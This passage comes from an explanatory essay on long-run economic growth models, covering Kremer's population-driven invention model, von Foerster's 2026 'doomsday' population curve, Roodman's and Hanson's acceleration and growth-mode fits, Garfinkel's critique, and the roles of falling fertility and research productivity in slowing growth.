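| 3 | 8 | 1,764 |

With fixed technology, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. With growing technology, output grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49 over successive generations. This example leaves out two things that hold real economies back: the supply of land is fixed, and ideas may get harder to find.

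### From food to people to ideas

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, included the land and applied the argument to the whole human past. If workers earn two-thirds of output and land the other third, his production formula is:

Y = A·p^(2/3)

Y is output, A is the level of technology and p is the number of people. Land doesn't appear because its quantity is fixed. The model then needs three steps.

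1. Output sets population. When people have more than they need to live, more of their children survive, and the population grows until income per person is back where it started. Income per person is A/p^(1/3), so if it always returns to the same level, p must rise with the cube of A. A 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people, who are no richer than before.
2. Population sets the rate of invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, however many others there are, and everyone can use the result. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate.
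3. Population grows three times as fast as technology, and technology grows in proportion to population. So the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself.

This is the growth equation with r = 2. Suppose a population of 100 million initially improves technology by 0.02% a year and so grows by 0.06% a year. It takes about 830 years to reach 200 million, but only about 420 more to reach 400 million.

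The first step goes back to Thomas Malthus, and the historical record broadly supports it. The economist Charles Jones writes in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) that average living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, although technology improved and population grew enormously.

The model applies to the world as a whole, or to a region that has no contact with any other, because ideas cross borders. The second step therefore doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich. Kremer compares Belgium with Zaire, which had more people. Belgium is rich because its schools and institutions allow it to use technology from around the world, most of which it did not invent.

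### Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, had fitted almost the same equation to population 33 years earlier, in a November 1960 paper in *Science*, but without an economic model. Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. The engineers argued that people are different because they can talk to one another. If they pool what they know, a whole population can act like a single player in a game against nature, and its chances improve as it grows.

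Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people. Their formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left before a fixed date, so the population doubles each time the remaining time halves and becomes infinite on that date. The date that fitted best was 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. That falls in mid-November, and they named Friday the 13th.

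The paper drew plenty of attention. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". *Science* printed two batches of letters in reply, and the cartoonist Walt Kelly referred to the paper in three cartoons, according to a list kept by Umpleby. In 1987 Umpleby wrote a note for *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The curve was holding up well, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was still ahead of it in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

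The formula didn't match the real population for much longer. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number. In early October 2026, with the date five weeks away, about 8.3 billion people are alive and the formula gives well over a trillion. The growth rate peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since halved.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted society to build a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the average family at slightly more than two children. Worldwide births per woman have since fallen from about 5 to 2.5, mostly without such a mechanism.

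### A million years of population

Kremer tested his model on population estimates going back to one million BC, when he puts the population at 125,000. He found a strong relation between the size of the population and its growth rate, which would not exist if technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population. In his simplest estimate, each additional billion people goes with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year, and growth is almost exactly zero when the population is zero, as the model requires. The table compares that slope with the data.

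| Start of period | People (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth from the fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

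The Black Death explains the row for 1300, and the last row reflects the slowdown in births. Population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% if long periods count for more than short ones. The slope hardly changes when Kremer drops the data from before 200 BC, and he also finds a positive relation in three other sets of population estimates.

Random errors in the old figures would work against the finding that larger populations grew faster. If historians put the population in 1000 too low, growth over the next century looks too fast, so a small population appears alongside rapid growth. Systematic errors are a bigger worry, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel has questioned how much the ancient data can support.

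The strength of the feedback is also uncertain. Kremer's more general estimates put r for population between about 1.9 and 2.4. Roodman uses a method that handles random shocks more carefully and gets a value nearer 1.5. All of these values imply acceleration because they are above 1.

### Regions that the sea cut off

Two quantities that rise over a long period often correlate by chance, so Kremer also compared regions that had developed in isolation. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges connecting the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These regions then had almost no contact until about 1500. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

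| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, Australia with its hunters and gatherers, and then Tasmania. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and ways of making fire, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. On the much smaller Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If land area had nothing to do with technology, the four regions that remained inhabited would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order.

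This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only four regions. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors didn't matter. The model predicts barely a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, and to match the Old World it needs a feedback about six times as strong as the one in the population data. Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including differences in land quality and the Sahara, which kept much of Africa nearly isolated from the rest of the Old World. The regional comparison supports the claim that more people bring faster invention, but it doesn't show how much faster.

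### Thousands of simulated histories

A plague in 1350 leaves fewer people to have ideas in 1400, so one shock can delay later growth. Roodman's model allows for this. At each instant, output grows at a rate that depends on its size, drifts up or down by a constant percentage, and receives a random shock whose effects carry forward. He fitted the model to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and got his r of 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Exponential growth, with r = 1, is eleven standard errors away.

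The fitted model can then simulate alternative histories. In one of twenty that Roodman plots, the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. When he starts from the actual output of 2019, the median run reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that a run never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

That last figure is valid only if the model is right, and his own checks show that the model leaves something out. He fitted it to the data before each date and checked where the next observation fell among its predictions. If the model were right, the observations should scatter evenly across its predictions. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated paths, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. The Industrial Revolution was too sudden for the model, and recent growth has been too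 slow and too steady. The date also depends on the choice of data. Starting the series a million years ago gives a median of 2060 with yearly figures after 1950, or 2041 with ten-yearly figures.

Roodman takes the 2047 result as a sign that an economy whose growth feeds on its own size is unstable and could shoot up or fall apart, not as a forecast. In one of his simulations with several inputs, a tiny difference in starting conditions determines whether an economy takes off. Two economies begin with the same population, but one has 0.03117 units each of technology, capital and skills and the other has 0.03107. The first stays almost unchanged for a very long time and then explodes around 1800, while the second never escapes poverty.

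He also tried adding natural resources that sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. At first, the growing stock of resources brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. Then the growing economy uses resources faster than they recover, and output plunges towards zero. The simulation assumes that people keep depleting resources at the same rate per unit of output however scarce they become, which real people might not do. But it shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting infinite output, so the absurdity of that prediction isn't enough reason to reject the whole family of models.

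### Where steady growth comes from

Rich countries have not behaved like these simulations. American output per person has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820, without much sign of acceleration. Solow's model fits this record, but only because it assumes steady growth. People in the model reinvest in machines, while the workforce and the level of technology grow at fixed rates that the economist chooses.

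Roodman examined what happens when output also feeds back into technology and the workforce. Constant growth then almost never occurs, because it requires r to be exactly 1. The economy explodes if r is slightly higher, and growth fades if r is slightly lower. Solow had objected to a similar knife-edge in the Harrod–Domar model.

Charles Jones found a way to get steady growth without such an exact balance. He used an idea production function, a formula for how fast technology improves given the number of researchers and the level already reached:

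dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of people looking for ideas, and δ is a constant that sets the pace. λ measures how much extra researchers speed up discovery. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and λ is below 1 if they often duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances. At β = 0, a fixed team improves technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, the team adds the same amount every year, so the percentage falls.

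With a fixed number of researchers, this is the growth equation again with r = 1 − β. Any β above zero therefore rules out acceleration, and even steady growth. But suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate n. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = δ·L^λ / A^β

The top of the fraction grows at λn a year, and the bottom grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Technology's growth rate stays constant only when the two match, which happens at λn/β. If λ is 1, β is 2 and the number of researchers grows 2% a year, technology grows 1% a year. If it grows faster than that for a while, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows back to 1%, so steady growth doesn't depend on starting at exactly the right rate.

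The formula also implies that if the number of researchers stops growing (n = 0), the long-run growth rate is zero. In the same example, technology growth would fall from 1% a year to 0.5% after fifty years and keep falling.

American history fits the formula awkwardly. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person held up. Jones's defenders can reply that L counts researchers, not citizens, and that the country could keep adding researchers for a long time by moving a larger share of its people into research. It could also use ideas from abroad. Both replies are reasonable, but the share of people in research can't rise forever.

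### What breaks the link to acceleration

Jones's formula gives steady growth only because it takes population growth, n, as given. In Kremer's model, better technology feeds more people, who include more inventors, so n rises as technology improves. When the two models are combined, population growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β multiplied by land's share of output. If land's share is a third and λ is 1, β would have to reach 3 to stop the acceleration.

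Kremer used this to find values of λ and β that fit both the ancient and the modern record. He assumed that technology now grows 2% a year and population 1% in the economies that do the research, which makes λ/β equal to 2. To match the old pattern, in which population growth was proportional to population, λ − β/3 must equal 1. These two conditions give λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6.

So the same idea production function can give acceleration for ten thousand years and steady growth afterwards, depending on whether extra output turns into extra people. While it did, the feedback loop was complete and growth sped up. Once richer families began to have fewer children, population growth no longer rose with output, so growth in technology stopped accelerating.

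Evidence that ideas are getting much harder to find doesn't rule out acceleration in a fully closed loop. Roodman reworked an estimate for the American economy from 1930 to 2015 and got a β of about 4. His model gives land and other natural resources only a tenth of output, so β would have to exceed 10 to prevent an explosion. But the explosion in his model requires people, skills, machines and research all to respond to output, and the size of the modern workforce largely doesn't respond.

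### Capital as a passenger

This account has mostly left out machines because they make little difference to it. Kremer omitted capital from his main formula and noted that including it would not substantially affect the analysis. If owners invest until the return on capital matches the interest they need, the stock of machines grows in step with output, and the economy responds more to better technology. With capital earning 30% of output, workers 60% and land 10%, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 10% more people instead of 3%. But capital only follows the growth that ideas make possible. If invention stopped, adding machines would bring the same diminishing returns that ended growth in Solow's economy.

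Land could answer that technology is part of his circuit too, and that it may improve itself without depending much on the number of people. Kremer considered this possibility and found that it could have produced the historical pattern only if technology's rate of improvement rose with the fourth power of the level already reached. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its percentage growth rate should have risen about eightfold, but nothing close to that happened. Kremer admits that a more complicated rule, with a power that was high in the past and has since dropped, would fit, though he considers it less plausible than one in which research needs people.

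The two accounts also differ on timing. Land dates capitalism to the cities of northern Italy, whereas Kremer finds population growth rising with population long before that, among farmers who mostly had no profits to reinvest. In the data up to 1960, he can find a break in 1800 after which population grew faster than the earlier relation implies, though it disappears when he includes the last two decades. His strongest concession to an account like Land's is that people may have become better at inventing around then, during the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because of changes in society. Capitalism could well have been one of those changes. But a single improvement in everyone's inventiveness would speed up growth at every population size without strengthening the feedback, so r would not change.

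## Growth as a sequence of exponential modes

If people became better inventors once, during the Industrial Revolution, growth would have jumped to a higher rate and stayed there. In Robin Hanson's growth-mode account, all of economic history consists of long periods of steady growth separated by jumps like this.

### How a small, fast economy overtakes a large, slow one

Suppose hunters produce 1,000 units of food a year and their output doubles every century. A few farmers produce 1 unit, and theirs doubles every ten years.

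| Year | Hunters' output | Farmers' output | Growth of the total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 1,414 | 32 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,024 | 2.8% |
| 150 | 2,828 | 32,768 | 6.6% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 1,048,576 | 7.1% |

Neither group's growth rate rises, but the economy's overall rate does, because the farmers go from a tiny part of the economy to nearly all of it. The overall rate then levels off.

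Hanson fitted a sum of this kind to 54 estimates of gross world product over two million years. He took most of them from the economist Brad De Long, who had inferred early income per person from the rate of population growth. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population estimates, which start with about ten thousand people.

A sum of four exponentials follows the series with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola has an average error of 10% and goes to infinity in 2004. But one of the four modes, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched nothing that Hanson could easily name. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried a formula in which the modes can affect each other:

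output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode and y the new one. When a is 1, this is the plain sum. The takeover is more abrupt when a is larger and very gradual when a is near zero. The best fit has a = 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers competing with hunters for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial methods improved farming.

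This version needs only three modes and has an average error of 1.7%. The figures below come from a draft of May 2000.

| Mode | Doubling time | Took over | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 | 7.6 |
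| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 145 | over 9.2 by 2000 |

The first row tracks the largest animal brains, which Hanson included because an economy had to wait for a creature with a human-sized brain.

The small errors are less impressive than they look. Hanson's fits should follow the data more closely than a hyperbola does, because each has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has about three. The errors also measure only the distance from De Long's series, which may be far from the true values, since nobody knows Bronze Age output to within 2%.

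### Doubling every two weeks

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming it would resemble the earlier ones. If the next speed-up matches one of the three in the table, the doubling time falls from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

He estimated when the next mode would arrive in a similar way. If industry takes over in 2020 and then lasts for as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next mode arrives in about 2067 or 2075. If it lasts for sixteen doublings, as the growth of brains did, the date is 2120. When he also counted the growth that industry had caused before 2020, he got 1976, 1996 and 2072, the first two of which had already passed.

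All of this rests on two transitions between economic modes and one between brains and economies. It also depends on the formula, since the plain sum of four modes fits almost as well but gives a next doubling time of anywhere from two or three weeks to four years.

Hanson's wording also changed from version to version. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) announced a first version, which put the current doubling time at 15 years and the next at between a month and four years. In the May 2000 draft, he wrote that the world "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century. By December he had changed this to "could see", and in the abstract of the final version he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

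### The record since 2000

Under the three-mode fit, growth in 2020 should have been about 5.7% a year, halfway between the rates of farming and industry, on its way up to 11.6%. Gross world product should have multiplied by about 2.7 from 2000 to 2019, but in Roodman's series it doubled. Hanson puts the average doubling time since 1980 at 24 years, or 2.9% growth a year, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A passage in *Hyperbolic growth*, a collection of excerpts on Gwern.net, puts growth at around 6% in 1965 and about 3.5% three doublings later. Before that, with rare exceptions, the growth rate had been higher after three doublings.

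Hanson had tested his method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The four-mode sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put industry's takeover in 2060. But it estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as the estimate from all the data. He concluded that the method was better at predicting growth rates than dates, but since 2000 its predicted growth rate has been wrong.

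One could keep the account but drop the six-year doubling time, which the economy has never reached. If the industrial mode instead doubles every 20 years, it grew about 45 times faster than farming, and Hanson's method gives a next doubling time of one to five months. If industry took over around 1900, as in the four-mode fit, it would have doubled as many times as farming did (7.6) by about 2052 and as many times as hunting did (8.9) by about 2078. The corrected forecast still puts a jump in this century, but it deserves less trust because its main number had to be replaced after 25 years.

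Hanson still defended the pattern in *Testing My Growth Model*, another Overcoming Bias post. He expected that within a century or so the economy would shift, in under five years, to doubling every month or faster. He also argued from prehistory that if hunting was a single mode, human behaviour should not have changed suddenly 50,000 years ago, as many archaeologists once thought it had. Newer finds, such as stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, suggest slower change. This is weak support, since it concerns behaviour and not growth. The post's timeline is also hard to reconcile with the 2000 fit. In the post, growth speeds up from about 100,000 years ago until farming reaches nearly full speed 5,000 years ago, but the fit puts most of that change into about 2,400 years.

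Falling birth rates have since given Hanson a reason to expect the industrial mode to end without a successor. In the post on innovation, he argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the economy. If population peaks in about thirty years and then shrinks, the economy shrinks too, and innovation nearly stops, perhaps for centuries.

Hanson estimates how much innovation is left by asking how long an economy that kept growing would take to produce as much as the shrinking one ever will. If growth doubles output every 24 years, and decline later halves it every 60, the answer is about 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the pace before the decline. A slower decline gives 92 years, and a faster one gives 58. Cheap human-level AI would remove the problem because machines could replace the missing people, but Hanson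 thought it would be "quite a challenge" to build it in time. The 2000 model cannot represent such a decline, since each mode in it grows at a fixed rate regardless of population.

### Were the earlier accelerations smooth or sudden?

The hyperbolic and growth-mode accounts use much the same data, and Ben Garfinkel doubts that the data can support either. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examines the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming to the twentieth century. Garfinkel found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book, and that newer archaeological estimates are, if anything, slightly at odds with the claim. He was confident only that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and he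 thought a single transition explained that speedup at least as well as a long-standing trend did.

The apparent acceleration of ancient population growth could be the result of an error in one figure. Kremer gives a population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth averaged about 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.061% in the second. If the AD 1 population was really 255 million, which is entirely possible, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed down.

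This is equally a problem for Hanson, whose farming mode relies on the same figures for early populations. A steady 909-year doubling time is no better established than a steady acceleration. In Garfinkel's preferred alternative to the hyperbola, growth in each era follows no clear pattern but stays below some rough ceiling.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the post. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use, but argued that removing them leaves continuous acceleration as the simpler theory. A model with three exponentials has more constants to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits the most reliable data, those after 1500, badly. When he fitted curves to the archaeological series, the jumps looked to him like the bumps that a noisy but continuous process produces anyway. Another commenter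 found sudden change more believable because he could name specific events that might have caused it, whereas the explanations of smooth growth seemed vague to him.

Roodman replied in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested one strength of feedback, r = 2 in the growth equation. Roodman's own estimate of 1.55 also leads to a singularity, so rejecting 2 doesn't rule one out. He also objected that Garfinkel, Hanson and nearly everyone else had judged how well curves fit without saying how large and how independent the errors should be. Without that, any curve can fit, since the errors absorb whatever it misses. But he accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, because the Industrial Revolution had been too sudden for his own model.

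Roodman thinks the difference matters less than it seems, because a series of ever faster exponentials is itself faster than exponential. In Hanson's figures, output doubled 8.9 times in the hunting mode before growth became about 2^7.9 times faster, and 7.6 times in the farming mode before growth became about 2^7.2 times faster. The growth rate therefore rose roughly as the 0.9 power of output, which corresponds to r = 1.9 in the growth equation, close to Kremer's 2. If the pattern continued, a mode with a two-week doubling time would last about four months, the next less than a day, and all later modes together only a few more minutes. Hanson did not extend the series that far. He thought the economy would probably reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

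Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concludes that very fast growth this century is plausible whether past growth followed a smooth hyperbola or a sequence of exponential modes. Its case is somewhat weaker if growth came in modes, because the next jump may not resemble the earlier ones. A smooth hyperbola also gives a reason to expect acceleration now, while growth in a sequence of modes can stay at one rate for a long time.

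Over the last three centuries, a sequence of jumps fits the record better than a smooth acceleration does. The growth rate rose quickly around the Industrial Revolution and has not kept rising since the 1960s. Data from before then are too poor to show which pattern fits better. The growth-mode account therefore rests on one well-recorded jump, which is very little evidence for predicting the size of the next.

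### What would start a new mode

Taken literally, Hanson's formula implies that the industrial economy has grown at the same rate since the beginning. In AD 1, it would have been smaller than the farming economy by a factor of about 10^96, too small to have existed. Roodman makes the same point about the sum of exponentials, under which our ape-like ancestors already had the beginnings of every later revolution. So something must have started industry at a particular time.

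Hanson suggests that some ways of growing may be impossible until the economy crosses a threshold of size, density or technical advancement. In another version, a larger economy gets more chances to stumble on a new mode, so a jump becomes likely at roughly a certain size. In both versions size matters, as in the hyperbolic account, but it affects only when the jump happens.

A new mode should then be visible inside the old economy before it takes over. Hanson's example is science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. In 1750, world output took about a century to double. He tentatively attributes the industrial mode to networks of specialists who exchange written knowledge, which spread new methods faster than the movement of seeds and tools between neighbours had.

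Most fast-growing sectors never change the economy's overall growth rate, because they slow down when they run out of customers, workers or materials from the rest of the economy. In 2000, Hanson suggested computing as a possible exception. Hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades, and some forecasters expected a desktop computer to match the brain's processing power in the mid-2020s, after which computers might replace most human labour. In Christiano's description of how this might happen, an automated sector that doubles every year or two adds about five percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about ten a year or two later.

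*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes an economy with a slow and a fast mode. In the slow mode, people invest until the return falls to the least they will accept for postponing consumption. If technology made investment profitable enough, the economy would enter the fast mode, where the world's total wealth would limit investment instead. This is close to Land's picture of capital feeding on its own output, except that in Hanson's version better technology has to raise the return first.

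## Why the acceleration of growth stopped after the mid-twentieth century

World output doubled in the 15 years to 1975, and it has not doubled that fast since. Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings since AD 1, using rounded figures from De Long's estimates. The last column gives the growth rate implied by each doubling time.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Average growth per year |
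|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |
| Later | more than 20 | under 3.5% |

Roodman's series has slightly faster recent growth, with output doubling in the 19 years to 2019. At his fitted r of 1.55, the three doublings after 1975 would have taken about 10, 7 and 5 years, and output would have gone to infinity around 2007.

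The acceleration had paused before. The doublings that ended in 1900 and 1940 took equally long, and then growth sped up again, which is partly why Christiano expected acceleration to return. But the present pause has lasted about two and a half doublings, and growth has slowed during it.

### How much of the slowdown is population

The world population growth rate peaked at over 2% a year in 1963, according to Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026), though some other estimates put the peak in 1968. For 2026, Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a growth rate of 0.83% and a population of 8.3 billion.

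In Kremer's model, the population growth rate rises in proportion to population. In 1960 there were 3.02 billion people and growth was 2.0%, or 0.66 percentage points per billion people. The same ratio would give 5.5% growth today. The world would be adding about 455 million people a year instead of 69 million, and its population would double every 13 years. Kremer's fitted slope is a little lower but still gives 4.3%.

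Slower population growth accounts for most of the fall in the growth of total output. From 1960 to 1975, output grew about 4.7% a year and population about 2%. From 2000 to 2019, output grew about 3.7% and population about 1.2%. Output per person therefore grew roughly 2.6% a year in both periods, though this could be off by a few tenths of a percentage point because the two output series aren't strictly comparable.

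Growth per person in the United States has been surprisingly stable at 2% a year for 150 years, according to *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023). The country was at or near the technological frontier for most of that time. World growth accelerated in the mid-twentieth century because population grew faster and countries such as Japan caught up using methods that already existed.

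Growth at the frontier has also slowed somewhat. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, productivity growth in advanced economies began to weaken about fifty years ago. Ageing makes the slowdown look worse when it is measured by output per person. If output per working-age adult grows 1.5% a year while the working-age share of the population shrinks 0.5% a year, output per person grows only about 1%. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2024), in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, therefore prefer to measure output per working-age adult.

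### Smaller families

Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to more people, which stopped happening during the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones. Parents with higher wages give up more income when they take time off to raise a child, and they spend more on each child's schooling, so richer societies have fewer children.

Births per woman worldwide fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.2 in 2025, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* and Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that the 2026 figure is at most 2.19, just below the level of about 2.20 that keeps the world's population stable in the long run. They accept that the difference is within measurement error, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility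 may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*.

Population will keep growing for decades anyway, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. The United Nations' central projection is a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

Wealth alone does not explain the transition. Singapore is rich, and its fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025 even though the government is spending close to S$7 billion on marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. But Thailand, which is far poorer, also has a rate of 0.87, and Colombia's is 1.01. The steepest falls are now in low- and middle-income countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that no standard explanation fits, and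 they conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Whatever the reason, the feedback loop breaks because extra output no longer brings extra people.

Smaller families explain why total output stopped accelerating better than they explain why progress at the technological frontier slowed. Inventions come from researchers, and the number of researchers kept rising long after birth rates fell. Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population.

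### Eighteen times the researchers for the same chip

Progress did not speed up as the number of researchers grew, although it should have. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, working paper 2017, published 2020) measures the number of researchers as research spending divided by the average pay of a highly educated worker. If that pay is $100,000, a firm that spends $10 million on research counts as having 100 researchers, even if some of the money goes on equipment. Research productivity is the growth rate that the research achieves divided by this number. If 100 researchers raise wheat yields 2% a year and the next generation needs 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

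| What improved | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| US productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

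Chip density doubled about every two years throughout, but the research needed to maintain that pace grew 18-fold. That figure depends on which firms' spending is included, and other ways of adding up the industry give factors from 8 to 26. The crop rows cover only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on pesticides and other crop protection, the declines shrink, and research productivity for cotton rises. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has still fallen about 5% a year, so research effort has to double every 13 or 14 years to keep growth constant.

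These factors don't show how steeply the difficulty rises with progress, because chips improved vastly more than crops did. The idea production function measures this with a parameter, β, which is higher when each advance makes further progress harder. In steady growth, β equals the growth of research effort divided by the growth of the result, assuming that twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. For chips, that is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), by John Fernald and Charles Jones, puts the growth of ideas at 1.61% a year and that of research effort at 4.2%, so β is about 2.6. With a fixed team of chip designers, the growth rate would have fallen by only about 13% each time density doubled, but about ten doublings would have slowed growth from 35% a year in 1971 to about 9% by 2014. With a fixed team working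 on the whole economy's technology, a single doubling would cut the growth rate by more than 80%.

Economists still disagree about whether growth slowed because ideas became harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had, if anything, risen. Asterisk puts the increase at 50% since 1977 and adds that breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, have tripled per dollar. Firms that patent more still grow faster, by about as much as they used to, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined.

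Asterisk's explanation is that better firms no longer take customers from worse ones as easily as they once did, so good inventions spread less. Patents are only a rough count of ideas, since patent offices and companies change their habits. But Bloom and colleagues count ideas directly only for new drugs. Elsewhere they infer them from results such as higher crop yields, so they would record an excellent seed that farmers never bought as a failure of research. Both studies may be right about what they measured.

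Ideas becoming harder to find cannot alone have ended the acceleration, since Kremer's model fits both the ancient acceleration and modern steady growth with the same value of β. The supply of people changed between the two periods.

### Gains that happen once

After birth rates fell, rich countries kept adding researchers by putting a larger share of their workers into research. Suppose a country's workforce grows 1% a year and, over fifty years, the share of workers in research rises from 1% to 4%. The number of researchers then grows about 3.8% a year, and with β at 2.6, technology can improve about 1.5% a year. When the share stops rising, the number of researchers grows only 1% a year, and technological progress slows towards 0.4% a year. The country stays richer than if the share had never risen.

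Schooling works the same way. A workforce can go from eight years of school to thirteen, but repeating that rise every half-century would eventually keep people in school for most of their lives. Jones attributes more than 80% of American growth since 1950 to education, a better match between people and jobs, and the rising share of the world's workers in research. The rest is about 0.4% a year, the same rate as in the example. On this view, temporary gains have kept growth at 2%, well above the rate it can sustain.

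The economic historian Robert Gordon is also pessimistic. He regards the burst of American productivity growth between 1996 and 2004 as temporary, and expects growth to return at best to the slower pace of 1973–1996.

This explanation is more useful for predicting future growth than for explaining the stall, because the one-off gains were still supporting growth when acceleration ended. The slowdown that Jones expects has also been slow to arrive. An early version of Jones (2002) was titled "The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth", and twenty years later he was still writing that growth could slow markedly. He adds that it might take longer still, because many talented people in China and India, and many talented women in other countries, never had the chance to do research.

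### Shirts and haircuts

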